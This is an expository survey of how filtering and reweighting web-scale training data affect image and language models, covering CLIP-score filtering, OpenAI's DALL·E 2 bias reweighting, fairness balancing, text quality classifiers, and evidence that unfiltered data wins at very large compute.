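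In a trial on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, this raised the successor's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, and its average from 0.550 to 0.560. When a smaller successor was trained on the final datasets, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.2%, but its average over the 38 tests fell from 0.612 to 0.609. That average includes ImageNet and its variants, which rose as a group, so the other tests must have fallen slightly overall. The drop in the average is small enough that it may be noise, but a developer looking only at ImageNet would have reported a clear success.

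Fang and colleagues give good evidence that fine-tuning the filter on ImageNet did more than prepare the successor for the ImageNet test. They compared it with adding ImageNet to the successor's training data. Adding ImageNet directly raised ImageNet accuracy to 75.7%, but did not improve accuracy on ObjectNet, a test with objects in unusual positions and settings (50.9%, against 51.1% without it). Fine-tuning the filter raised ObjectNet accuracy to 53.6% and also helped with sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet's categories. The benefit therefore extends to new kinds of pictures, though mostly of the same categories of objects.

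Choosing how strictly to filter involves a similar choice. Shechter and Carmon found that keeping the top 10% of pairs gave better ImageNet accuracy than keeping the top 20%, but a worse average. Someone has to choose which result matters more, and in practice that choice is often based on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) states that "every data selection method inherently has a target." Its experiments explicitly select web text that resembles benchmark questions. Models trained this way did best on the benchmarks they had targeted, but their broader abilities were weaker. When the researchers targeted 39 different benchmarks instead, the models remained competitive on the original ones.

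Training a filter for a broader set of tasks doesn't automatically help. Shechter and Carmon trained a filter to choose data that improved a model's performance on certain downstream tasks. Expanding those tasks from ImageNet alone to 22 datasets made no real difference, perhaps because ImageNet still supplied most of the examples. When they gave every dataset equal weight, the average score fell from 0.330 to 0.311. Some of the datasets were tiny, so the filter probably saw the same few examples too often.

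### What the usual tests miss

Pouget and colleagues also ran experiments that rule out some simple explanations for why models trained on English-only data did worse on the international tests than models trained on worldwide data.

The English-only model had learned less about what different places look like, so a lack of words alone can't explain its trouble with foreign pictures. Pouget and colleagues tested this by ignoring the text network and training a simple classifier on the image embeddings to predict the country each picture came from, using up to 25 photographs per country. On one set of everyday objects, the classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only model's embeddings and 37.1% with the worldwide model's.

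A multilingual test does not necessarily reveal the problem either. The team tried one with 3,600 images from regions where people speak 36 languages. With English captions, the models showed no significant differences. Many of the non-Western pictures looked like tourist photographs, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

Better quality control didn't remove the damage either. Pouget and colleagues trained an image-text filter on worldwide data, used it to discard about 60% of the pairs, and then repeated the experiment at a smaller scale. The English-only model still did worse than the model trained on worldwide data translated into English, scoring 28.2% against 30.7% on landmarks and 46.1% against 48.3% on household objects. Its lead on ImageNet was only 0.6 points.

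These experiments all test a language filter. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison that the audit of DataComp had left open, in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They used OpenAI's larger CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs from a huge web collection, then trained one model on those pairs and another on 5 billion English pairs chosen at random. The model trained on CLIP-filtered data did better on Western-centred tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. Because both datasets were in English, the worse results can't be due only to the removal of other languages.

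Wang and colleagues also built a filter from a model trained on raw multilingual web data, but it too reduced cultural diversity. One explanation is that a filter can't easily distinguish unfamiliar things from mistakes. If a festival appeared only twice in its training data, the filter has little basis for judging whether a caption describes it.

The usual tests also understate the value of the data a filter removes. When Wang and colleagues expanded their raw dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs without increasing total training, their largest model's accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on ImageNet, but by 5.4 points on predicting where household photographs came from.

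Part of the loss is easy to recover. In Pouget and colleagues' experiments, drawing one training example in six from the translated worldwide data and the rest from the English-only set raised landmark accuracy from 43.8% to 46.4% while barely changing ImageNet accuracy. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) also supports translation. It translated every caption in DataComp's 128-million-pair pool into English to separate the value of foreign images from the difficulty of foreign languages.

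### Stronger curators

The finding that model quality and filter quality are unrelated applies to off-the-shelf CLIP models used with a cut-off on their similarity scores. It holds less well when developers train the curator to filter. In one of Shechter and Carmon's experiments, the filter was a small scoring network on top of a frozen CLIP model, trained to predict which pairs would help a successor. Replacing the CLIP model with a stronger one raised the successor's ImageNet accuracy from 31.6% to 32.5%, and using a weaker one lowered accuracy to 28.7%.

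Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, revise the old result further. Earlier researchers had often found that a bigger selecting model could harm a smaller successor, perhaps by choosing examples too hard for it to learn. Udandarao and colleagues had a large model choose examples while the small one was still training. One of their scoring rules subtracts the large model's error on a batch from the small model's:

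$$\text{score}=\text{error of small model}-\text{error of large model}$$

A batch scores highly if the large model handles it well and the small model doesn't yet. Mislabelled pictures score low because both models get them wrong, and pictures the small model has already learned score low because both get them right. With this kind of selection, large models worked well at choosing training data for small ones. A fixed CLIP threshold doesn't adjust for what the model being trained has already learned.

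A more capable model does not necessarily make a better filter. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes a filter built from a language model that can also read images, which makes it far more versatile than CLIP. Its average on DataComp's tests was only comparable with that of Fang and colleagues' filter. It did better on retrieval, which the researchers suspect is because it gives higher scores to fluent, readable captions. If they are right, a stronger model may introduce its own biases, such as marking down a clumsy but accurate caption. Similarly, when selecting training text for language models, a very simple classifier has outperformed scores from a large language model.

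The contamination result is the hardest to extend to language models. They are pretrained on enormous amounts of poor text and can still learn later to tell good text from bad. Their developers can describe the standard in words or train them on examples of it, neither of which was part of the CLIP experiment. Bad examples in that later training could still do the same kind of harm, but we can't tell from Fang and colleagues' results how many it would take.

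Curators seem likely to depend more on benchmarks as they improve. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents were given a pool of data and could write a selection rule, train a model, look at its scores and try again. On DataComp's smallest pool, Anthropic's Claude Code beat the standard rule of keeping the top 30% by CLIP score. On a separate task, choosing 10,000 examples to teach a model to answer questions about images, Claude Code averaged 33.7, versus 32.5 for the best of ten random selections and 33.3 for the better of two published methods.

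The agents mostly made small adjustments, such as changing how many examples came from each source. In one ten-round session that Kang and colleagues describe in detail, only two rounds introduced a new kind of rule. The agents received scores on each benchmark after every round, and the researchers recorded the best score of each session, so the same tests both guided the search and judged the result. An agent's scores therefore don't fall when its changes harm something the tests leave out. DataComp's 38 tests do include one on household objects from around the world, but an agent steering by the average could lose several points on that test and offset them with a small gain on ImageNet and its variants.

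## Correcting a filter's skew by reweighting what remains

A developer who still has the unfiltered pool can correct part of a filter's skew without restoring the removed data, by giving some of the remaining items more weight in training. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, after filters meant to remove violent and sexual images also changed how often women appeared.

### How OpenAI noticed

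OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from June 2022, explains how the company built the filters. Staff gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, trained image classifiers on them, and had people label the images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They set the thresholds to catch nearly all the images that broke the rules, accepting many false positives, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of a dataset of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

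To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced images of almost only men, while the unfiltered model produced images of more men than women.

The filters used only images, so the captions gave a separate measure of their effect. OpenAI counted a handful of words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 8.5% (0.86/0.94 ≈ 0.915). That seems too small to explain the pictures of CEOs. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the images of women in some settings than in others, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

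The loss resembles the lower pass rate for female faces in the DataComp audit. OpenAI suggests two explanations. The original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may be biased against pictures of women. The word counts can't show how much each contributed to the loss.

### Turning a classifier into weights

For the repair, OpenAI adapted a method from Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*. It starts with a new classifier that sees equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and guesses which dataset each came from. Let $p_u(x)$ be the density of images like $x$ in the unfiltered data, meaning roughly how common they are, and $p_f(x)$ their density in the filtered data. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier gives

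$$P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_u(x)+p_f(x)}$$

Dividing this by the probability of "filtered" cancels the denominator and leaves the ratio of the two densities, which becomes the image's weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}$$

An image that the classifier rates 80% likely to be from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In training, developers multiply the model's error $\ell(x)$ on each image by its weight. The average over the filtered data then equals the average over the unfiltered data, provided that every kind of image survives in some number:

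$$\sum_x p_f(x)\,\frac{p_u(x)}{p_f(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_u(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The weight also has a simple meaning in terms of pass rates. If a kind of image passes at rate $r(x)$ and the whole pool passes at rate $\bar r$, then $p_f(x)=p_u(x)\,r(x)/\bar r$, so $w(x)=\bar r/r(x)$. Here is the arithmetic for an invented pool of 1,000 photographs, of which 680 pass:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) |
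| Pass rate | 50% | 80% |
| After filtering | 200 (29.4%) | 480 (70.6%) |
| Weight | 0.68/0.50 = 1.36 | 0.68/0.80 = 0.85 |
| Weighted count | 272 (40%) | 408 (60%) |

The method works only if the classifier is fairly weak. Every image in the filtered set passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would assign them all a pass rate of 100%, give them equal weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a linear probe, which takes a single weighted sum of the numbers in a small CLIP model's embedding. The probe can recognise broad kinds of picture but can't reproduce the filter's decisions. Because it relies on CLIP's embedding, a group that CLIP can't tell apart from others gets no correction of its own.

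In the reweighted data, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered data and "man" 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the wrong order; The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* matches each word to the right figure.) The ratio of "woman" to "man" was about 2% lower than in the unfiltered data, compared with 8.5% lower before reweighting. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights and found that it behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples, but did not quantify the improvement.

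The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as CEOs, and reweighting the filtered data to match the unfiltered pool leaves that bias in place. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes how OpenAI addressed it separately, with a system-level change for prompts such as "firefighter" that specify no race or gender. After the change, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

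### What weights can't bring back

Choi and colleagues assume that the biased dataset and the one it should resemble contain the same kinds of items in different proportions. A filter with a hard threshold breaks that assumption because it is meant to remove some kinds entirely, such as pornography, and it can remove harmless material in the same way. Given the prompt "military protest", the filtered GLIDE model almost never drew guns, according to an OpenAI caption reproduced in *How OpenAI Reduces risks for DALL·E 2* (Bouchard, 2022). Giving more weight to pictures of guns could correct this only if some had survived the filter.

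A restored total can hide such a gap. Suppose that 100 of the 400 women in the example were swimmers and the filter removed them all, so that no reweighting could bring them back. Weights based on gender alone would return women to 40% of the data, but all of them would be non-swimmers, who made up only 30% of the original pool. If the classifier also recognised swimmers, the weights would instead restore the original ratio of non-swimming women to men, and women would make up a third of the data.

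Reweighting also gives the largest weights to the remaining images that most resemble the removed ones, so an explicit image that slipped past the filter could count several times over. OpenAI chose a strict filter, which makes this less likely but also removes more harmless images, creating more skew to correct.

Very large weights are a problem even for harmless groups. If a group supplies 1,000 of 10,000 images and only 10 survive the filter, while half of the other 9,000 do, the overall pass rate is 45.1% and each of the ten gets a weight of about 45. This restores the group's original share, but the model learns about the group from only ten images. OpenAI found that early versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images verbatim, and that all the reproduced images had many near-duplicates in the data. After it removed almost a quarter of the dataset as near-duplicates, it found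 no more copies in a search over 50,000 prompts. Large weights counteract this kind of fix, since a weight of 45 acts much like 45 copies of an image. Capping the weights would limit the repetition but leave some of the skew.

Weights can also lose their effect over long training. In Byrd and Lipton's *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights changed image classifiers early in training, but after enough passes through the data most weightings made no visible difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same fading effect on photographs of cats and dogs. This probably happens because a large network eventually fits every example, whatever its weight. The problem matters less for models trained on billions of examples only a few times each.

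### Choosing a different balance

OpenAI tried to match the pool it started with. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, instead set a target of their own and trained more than 150 models to see what balancing the data would do. They give each image-text pair a weight $q$ so that, as nearly as possible,

$$\mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)]=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[q(s-\pi)y]=0$$

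Here $s$ is 1 if the pair depicts a woman and 0 otherwise, $\pi$ is the target share of women, and $y$ is 1 if the pair depicts a given occupation. The equation on the left sets the share of women in the whole dataset, and the one on the right sets the same share within an occupation, such as nurses. The team restricted $q$ to between 0 and 1 and kept each pair with probability $q$, so no pair needed a large weight. Balancing removed about 10% of the data. The labels for gender and occupation came from an image classifier and from word patterns in the captions, so any errors in those labels also affect the correction.

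Balancing worked well against what the team calls representation bias, a model's tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. This bias changed sharply even when only the last 10% of training used balanced data. Links between gender and occupation weakened more gradually, depending on the amount of balanced training, whether it came early or late. This is a reason for caution about how thoroughly OpenAI repaired GLIDE, because that repair was also a round of fine-tuning and "a ceo" is an occupation, although GLIDE is a different kind of model.

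A model might still link pilots with men indirectly, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. The team therefore also removed correlations between gender and related concepts suggested by a language model, such as "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further but made the occupation bias worse, probably because one set of weights couldn't satisfy so many conditions at once.

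A later experiment with SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP, shows most clearly how much skew remained after balancing. The researchers showed the model one photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. On one set of faces, balancing cut the gender gap for the most skewed occupation from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, which means the model picked one gender about 65% of the time instead of about 69%. On two other sets, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points and from 28.4 to 20.5. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing data is useful but insufficient for fair behaviour.

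Balancing also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people, which helped the CLIP models classify objects but hurt their retrieval, because the retrieval tests include many pictures of people. The SigLIP model, whose training pairs had also been filtered for image-text similarity, avoided this trade-off. With balancing, its ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5% and its score on one retrieval test rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. So a developer can combine balancing with something like CLIP filtering without lowering a model's scores on the usual tests.

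Google DeepMind later used the technique in a released model. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that representation bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3% between two models of the same size. The old model preferred "men" for random images more than 85% of the time, and the new figure corresponds to about 57%. SigLIP 2 also had new training objectives and a different language mix, so balancing may not explain the whole drop. The team saw little or no benefit when they broke down results by household income and by region.

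Reweighting can also narrow the gap between groups by making one group worse off. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a related method that weights training examples until group and outcome are independent. When a minority group really did have more cases of a condition, reweighting caused the classifier to miss about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of that group. Roughly three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from these additional missed cases, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulation covered medical-style prediction, not image data, but the balancing in *CLIP the Bias* also forces two variables to be independent. OpenAI's weights don't, since they are meant only to restore the associations that were in the pool.

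### Correcting during selection

*FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) corrects skew while choosing which images to keep. It builds on SemDeDup, which uses CLIP embeddings to sort images into clusters, finds groups of near-duplicates within each cluster, and keeps the image in each group that is farthest from the cluster's centre. Earlier tests had shown that even a random choice works about as well, so the team could choose by a different criterion.

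FairDeDup uses 110 written descriptions of people, combining age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. As it works through a cluster, it tracks which description the images kept so far match least, then keeps the image that best matches that description from the next group of duplicates. It does this separately in each cluster, so that extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing female doctors.

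The team trained CLIP models on LAION-400M and on two half-size versions of it, then measured how much better each model recognised people's occupations for one gender than for the other.

| | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender gap, worst occupation | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger people, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
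| ImageNet, correct label among top five guesses | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

FairDeDup corrected the worst gender gap without hurting ImageNet performance, but the average age gap in the table widened. The differences in the averages are small enough that another training run might change them. A separate test on labelled photographs measured the effect on the data more directly. SemDeDup had reduced minority groups' share of the photographs, and FairDeDup reversed about two fifths of that loss for gender and for age, and about three quarters for skin tone.

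Choosing among near-duplicates avoids large weights, but it can only choose from the images in each cluster. If CLIP has put male and female dancers into separate clusters, FairDeDup can't balance them against each other. CLIP also decides which images match each description, so its blind spots affect the correction as well as the original selection. The method also can't recover images that CLIP filtering had already removed from LAION-400M.

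### What a correction needs

OpenAI could calculate its weights because it had kept the unfiltered pool. Nobody could do the same for LAION's datasets without collecting the rejected pairs again.

Someone also has to name the groups that matter. Balancing and FairDeDup need the names from the start. OpenAI's weights can be computed without them, but OpenAI checked the weights using caption words that staff picked by hand. A group that captions rarely mention, such as older people, could lose much of its share of the data without showing up in that check.

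The comparison model was just as important. Without a GLIDE model trained on unfiltered data, OpenAI could easily have attributed the all-male images of CEOs to the web data rather than the filter. This check requires training a second model, though one smaller than the final product may be enough, as it was here.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for the worst material, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. By default, DALL·E 3 then tended to show people who looked white, female and young, a skew that OpenAI likens to DALL·E 2's. The company responded by having ChatGPT, which writes the detailed prompts for DALL·E 3, describe a wider range of people.

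## Quality classifiers for language-model text, and the case for filtering less

The image filters for DALL·E 2 removed about 5% of the data, but filters for language-model text often remove 90% or more, which leaves far less to reweight. The main tool is a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how much they resemble a chosen set of good examples. Keeping only the top-scoring documents improves test results at the budgets most developers have. But in experiments published in 2026, large enough models trained for long enough did better without any filter.

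### Two ways to build a quality classifier

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) applies DataComp's approach to text, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl. The organisers' own filter uses fastText, a simple classifier that averages learned vectors for the words and short phrases in a document.

The classifier learned from two sets of documents. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the good set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants, with popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. It didn't come from encyclopedias or books. The other set was a random sample of web pages. mlfoundations, which published the classifier, labels everything in this second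 set "low-quality", so the classifier learned from any excellent essay there as an example of bad text. The method can still work as long as most of the sample is worse than the good set.

FineWeb-Edu starts from a written standard instead. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large language model from Meta, grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a much smaller model on 410,000 of the pages to reproduce the grades. The small model graded all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, an already cleaned web dataset, and the team kept the pages graded 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Grading FineWeb this way took 6,000 GPU hours, far fewer than the large model would have needed.

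The team tested the small model on the other 50,000 pages, and it scored 82% on F1, a measure that counts both wrongly kept and wrongly discarded pages. The team treated Llama's grades as the truth, so the score measures how well the small model reproduces Llama's grades, not whether either model can recognise a page that teaches something.

The filter did help. The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. With FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The threshold of 3 was a compromise between performance on tests like these and performance on others, such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

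Both classifiers remain in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends them to other languages and tests them on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The choice between the two made only a modest difference, which is a little surprising because one selects text like forum answers and assistant replies and the other selects text like school lessons. Perhaps removing the junk that both reject matters most.

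### What the grades favour

Researchers were auditing text filters for years before FineWeb-Edu. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the list of banned words used to clean C4, a popular web dataset, disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. The following year, Gururangan and colleagues built a quality classifier like the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and found that it gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier and more urban parts of the United States. Lucy and colleagues later used self-descriptions on people's websites to study whose pages common filters remove.

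The FineWeb team published some evidence of this kind about its own filter. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages on education, history and politics than FineWeb does, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. The team also found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting text from Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code, while a model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting tweets in African American English and text from Reddit and from 4chan and Gab, two sites known for extremist posts.

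This evidence comes from trained models as well as pass rates, but it doesn't prove that there was a mistake. A filter for educational value should score a textbook above a tweet. That becomes a problem when a developer uses the filter to choose nearly all the training data for a general-purpose model.

Style also affects the grade. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages (7% in the paper's summary) went from rejected to accepted. That would be a large addition, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. Some of the higher grades may be fair, because rewording can remove clutter and make a page easier to follow.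 But reworded pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas tested, so authors who write informally are at a disadvantage.

Some of the problem starts with the large model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 pages by the same criteria, with three students per page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points below those of a later Llama model. The researchers had picked the pages whose scores changed most when the text was reworded, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. If Llama scored every page too high by the same amount, a developer could correct for it by raising the threshold. Errors that depend on a page's style are harder to fix, because they change which pages rank highest.

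A quality score can also be used for a purpose it wasn't designed for. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual language model whose developers didn't run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered the dataset already filtered by its education prompt. Educational pages are probably less toxic than the average web page, but a history lesson full of slurs could still get a high education score.

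### The score is a ratio

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what a DCLM-style classifier selects. Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of document $x$ among the good examples and $p_{LQ}(x)$ its probability in the pool. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{LQ}(x)}$$

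OpenAI used Bayes' rule in the same way to compute its weights for DALL·E 2, but here the ratio determines whether a document stays at all. Because the score $s$ increases with $r$, ranking documents by $s$ gives the same order as ranking them by $r$.

A document with probability 0.02 among the good examples and 0.04 in the pool has a ratio of 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Another, with probability 0.005 among the good examples and 0.001 in the pool, has a ratio of 0.005/0.001 = 5. The first is four times as probable among the good examples, but the second ranks higher because documents like it are much rarer in the pool.

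The same arithmetic shows what the filtered dataset looks like. Here are three invented kinds of document and a filter that keeps everything with a ratio of at least 1:

| Kind | Share of good examples | Share of pool | $r$ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 0.5 | No |
| B | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | Yes |
| C | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.25 | Yes |

Kind A disappears, although it was the most common of the three among the good examples. Kinds B and C were equally common there, but the filtered dataset contains four times as much of C, because the filter keeps the pool's proportions among whatever passes. In symbols, with $\tau$ as the cut-off, the filtered data has the density

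$$p_{\text{filtered}}(x)=w(x)\,p_{HQ}(x),\qquad w(x)\propto\begin{cases}1/r(x) & \text{if } r(x)\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To reproduce the good set, a filter would have to give every part of it the same weight, but this one gives part of it a weight of zero.

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the consequences with 350-million-parameter models. They tried several sets of good examples and, for each, kept smaller and smaller fractions of a large web dataset. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, generally rose as the filter got stricter. The exception was when the good examples were mathematical web pages, probably because the strictest filter chose text that was too specialised.

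They also measured each model's loss on the good examples, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. For most sets of good examples, the loss fell at first as the filter got stricter, then rose. It should have kept falling if filtering worked by imitating the good set. For two sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the whole pool. Loss fell steadily only when the good examples were ARC-Easy's own questions.

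To find out why, the team sorted one good set into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, loss kept falling on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom one. The bottom group consisted of good examples that resembled ordinary web text, like kind A in the table. The top group was also closest to the benchmark questions, which explains how test scores could improve while the model got worse at predicting the good set as a whole.

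The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that found a split in the opposite direction. Selecting text for its writing style gave the best next-token prediction but barely improved test results over random selection. Loss and test accuracy usually move together, but apparently not reliably enough to substitute one for the other when comparing filters.

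In another experiment by Nait Saada and colleagues, filtering web text twice worked better than filtering it once. They report that a model trained on the top 1% of text from a second round of classifier filtering scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the "good set", which was the top 20% of the web pool by an earlier classifier's scores. The good set was large enough that neither model had to repeat any text. Because the good set was itself filtered web text, the experiment doesn't show that web pages are better training data than carefully written text.

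Finally, the researchers tested whether the classifier ranks text on a general scale of quality. If it does, a model trained on clean text should predict dirty text better than a model trained on the dirty text itself, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling its words, but not when they used classifier scores to decide what was clean. They conclude that the score is closer to a measure of how well text matches a particular style or subject, and that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text.

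### Good data runs out

Nait Saada and colleagues deliberately kept enough text that no model had to train on any of it twice. Developers often don't have enough filtered text to avoid repetition. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that FineWeb-Edu and DCLM both discard about 90% of their data, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Reaching that total with FineWeb-Edu alone would take more than eleven passes through it.

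*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured how repetition makes image-caption pairs less useful for training. The study took DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and applied LAION's rule of keeping pairs with CLIP scores above 0.28, which left about 10%. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tests than the model trained on the whole pool. Its lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million examples the model trained on the whole pool did better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

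They describe this with a standard formula for the error $y$ after $n$ training examples, to which they add a penalty for repetition:

$$y=a\,n^{b}+d,\qquad b_{k+1}=b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau}$$

The exponent $b$ is negative, and the error falls faster the further $b$ is below zero. An example's exponent halves every $\tau$ repeats, so $\tau$ is a half-life. Suppose good pairs start with an exponent three times as strong as that of raw pairs and have a half-life of ten repeats. By the twenty-first viewing, a good pair's exponent has fallen to a quarter of its original strength. That is three quarters the strength of a fresh raw pair's exponent, so the raw pair now reduces the error more.

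The best threshold therefore depends on the length of the training run. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10–20% by CLIP score worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order reversed. DataComp's top-30% rule came from runs at a fixed budget for each pool size, so it doesn't generalize to all training lengths.

Pool size matters in the same way. In *Fasttext vs BERT*, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters did better when trained on the top 20% of filtered web text than on the top 10%. The researchers expected the opposite result with a larger starting pool.

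### When no filter wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto tested the extreme case of this for language models, where a developer has a fixed pool of text and enough computing power to get the best from it. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
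| At least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (also removes duplicates and applies the quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version for longer and longer, and compared the lowest loss each version could reach. The whole pool seemed unlikely ever to beat the four looser filters for the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, but it beat all five filters after enough training for models with 330 million parameters or more.

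In their main comparison, Mohri and colleagues measured loss on two filtered datasets, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, and on a set of synthetic textbook-style documents. The models trained on unfiltered data did better even on this text, although nearly 72% of the tokens in the pool had failed the English filter. The larger models apparently learned enough from the remaining text, or from the foreign text itself, to predict English better than models trained only on what the filter kept.

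The comparison with the quality classifier is harder to interpret because the classifier kept only about 14 million tokens, and a model with 330 million parameters can memorise much of so small a dataset. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens from DCLM-Baseline, slightly more than the RefinedWeb version contained, and training on the whole pool still worked better.

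They then added two kinds of junk: random strings of invented words, and extra web pages with their words in random order. The small model got worse, but the 330-million-parameter model handled the random strings well and improved with the shuffled pages, except in the most extreme case, where they outnumbered normal text eight to one. A page with shuffled words still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together. The researchers suggest that a large network has enough capacity to handle junk separately from useful text, while in a small one the two compete for capacity.

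### From a small pool to the whole web

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the web, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger pools, using only RefinedWeb's rules as the filter. A billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool needed about one pass through 670 million tokens to beat the same model trained on filtered data. It needed three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. The total training needed therefore grew about 150-fold as the pool grew 15-fold, though bigger models needed fewer passes.

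Extending these trends to all 240 trillion tokens in DCLM's pool, they estimate that training on unfiltered data would beat training on filtered data at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs at about $5\times10^{26}$, roughly 2,000 times smaller, and cite a forecast that runs will reach $10^{29}$ by 2030.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives an idea of the model involved. If it made four passes through the pool, its number of parameters would be

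$$\frac{10^{30}}{6\times4\times(2.4\times10^{14})}\approx1.7\times10^{14}$$

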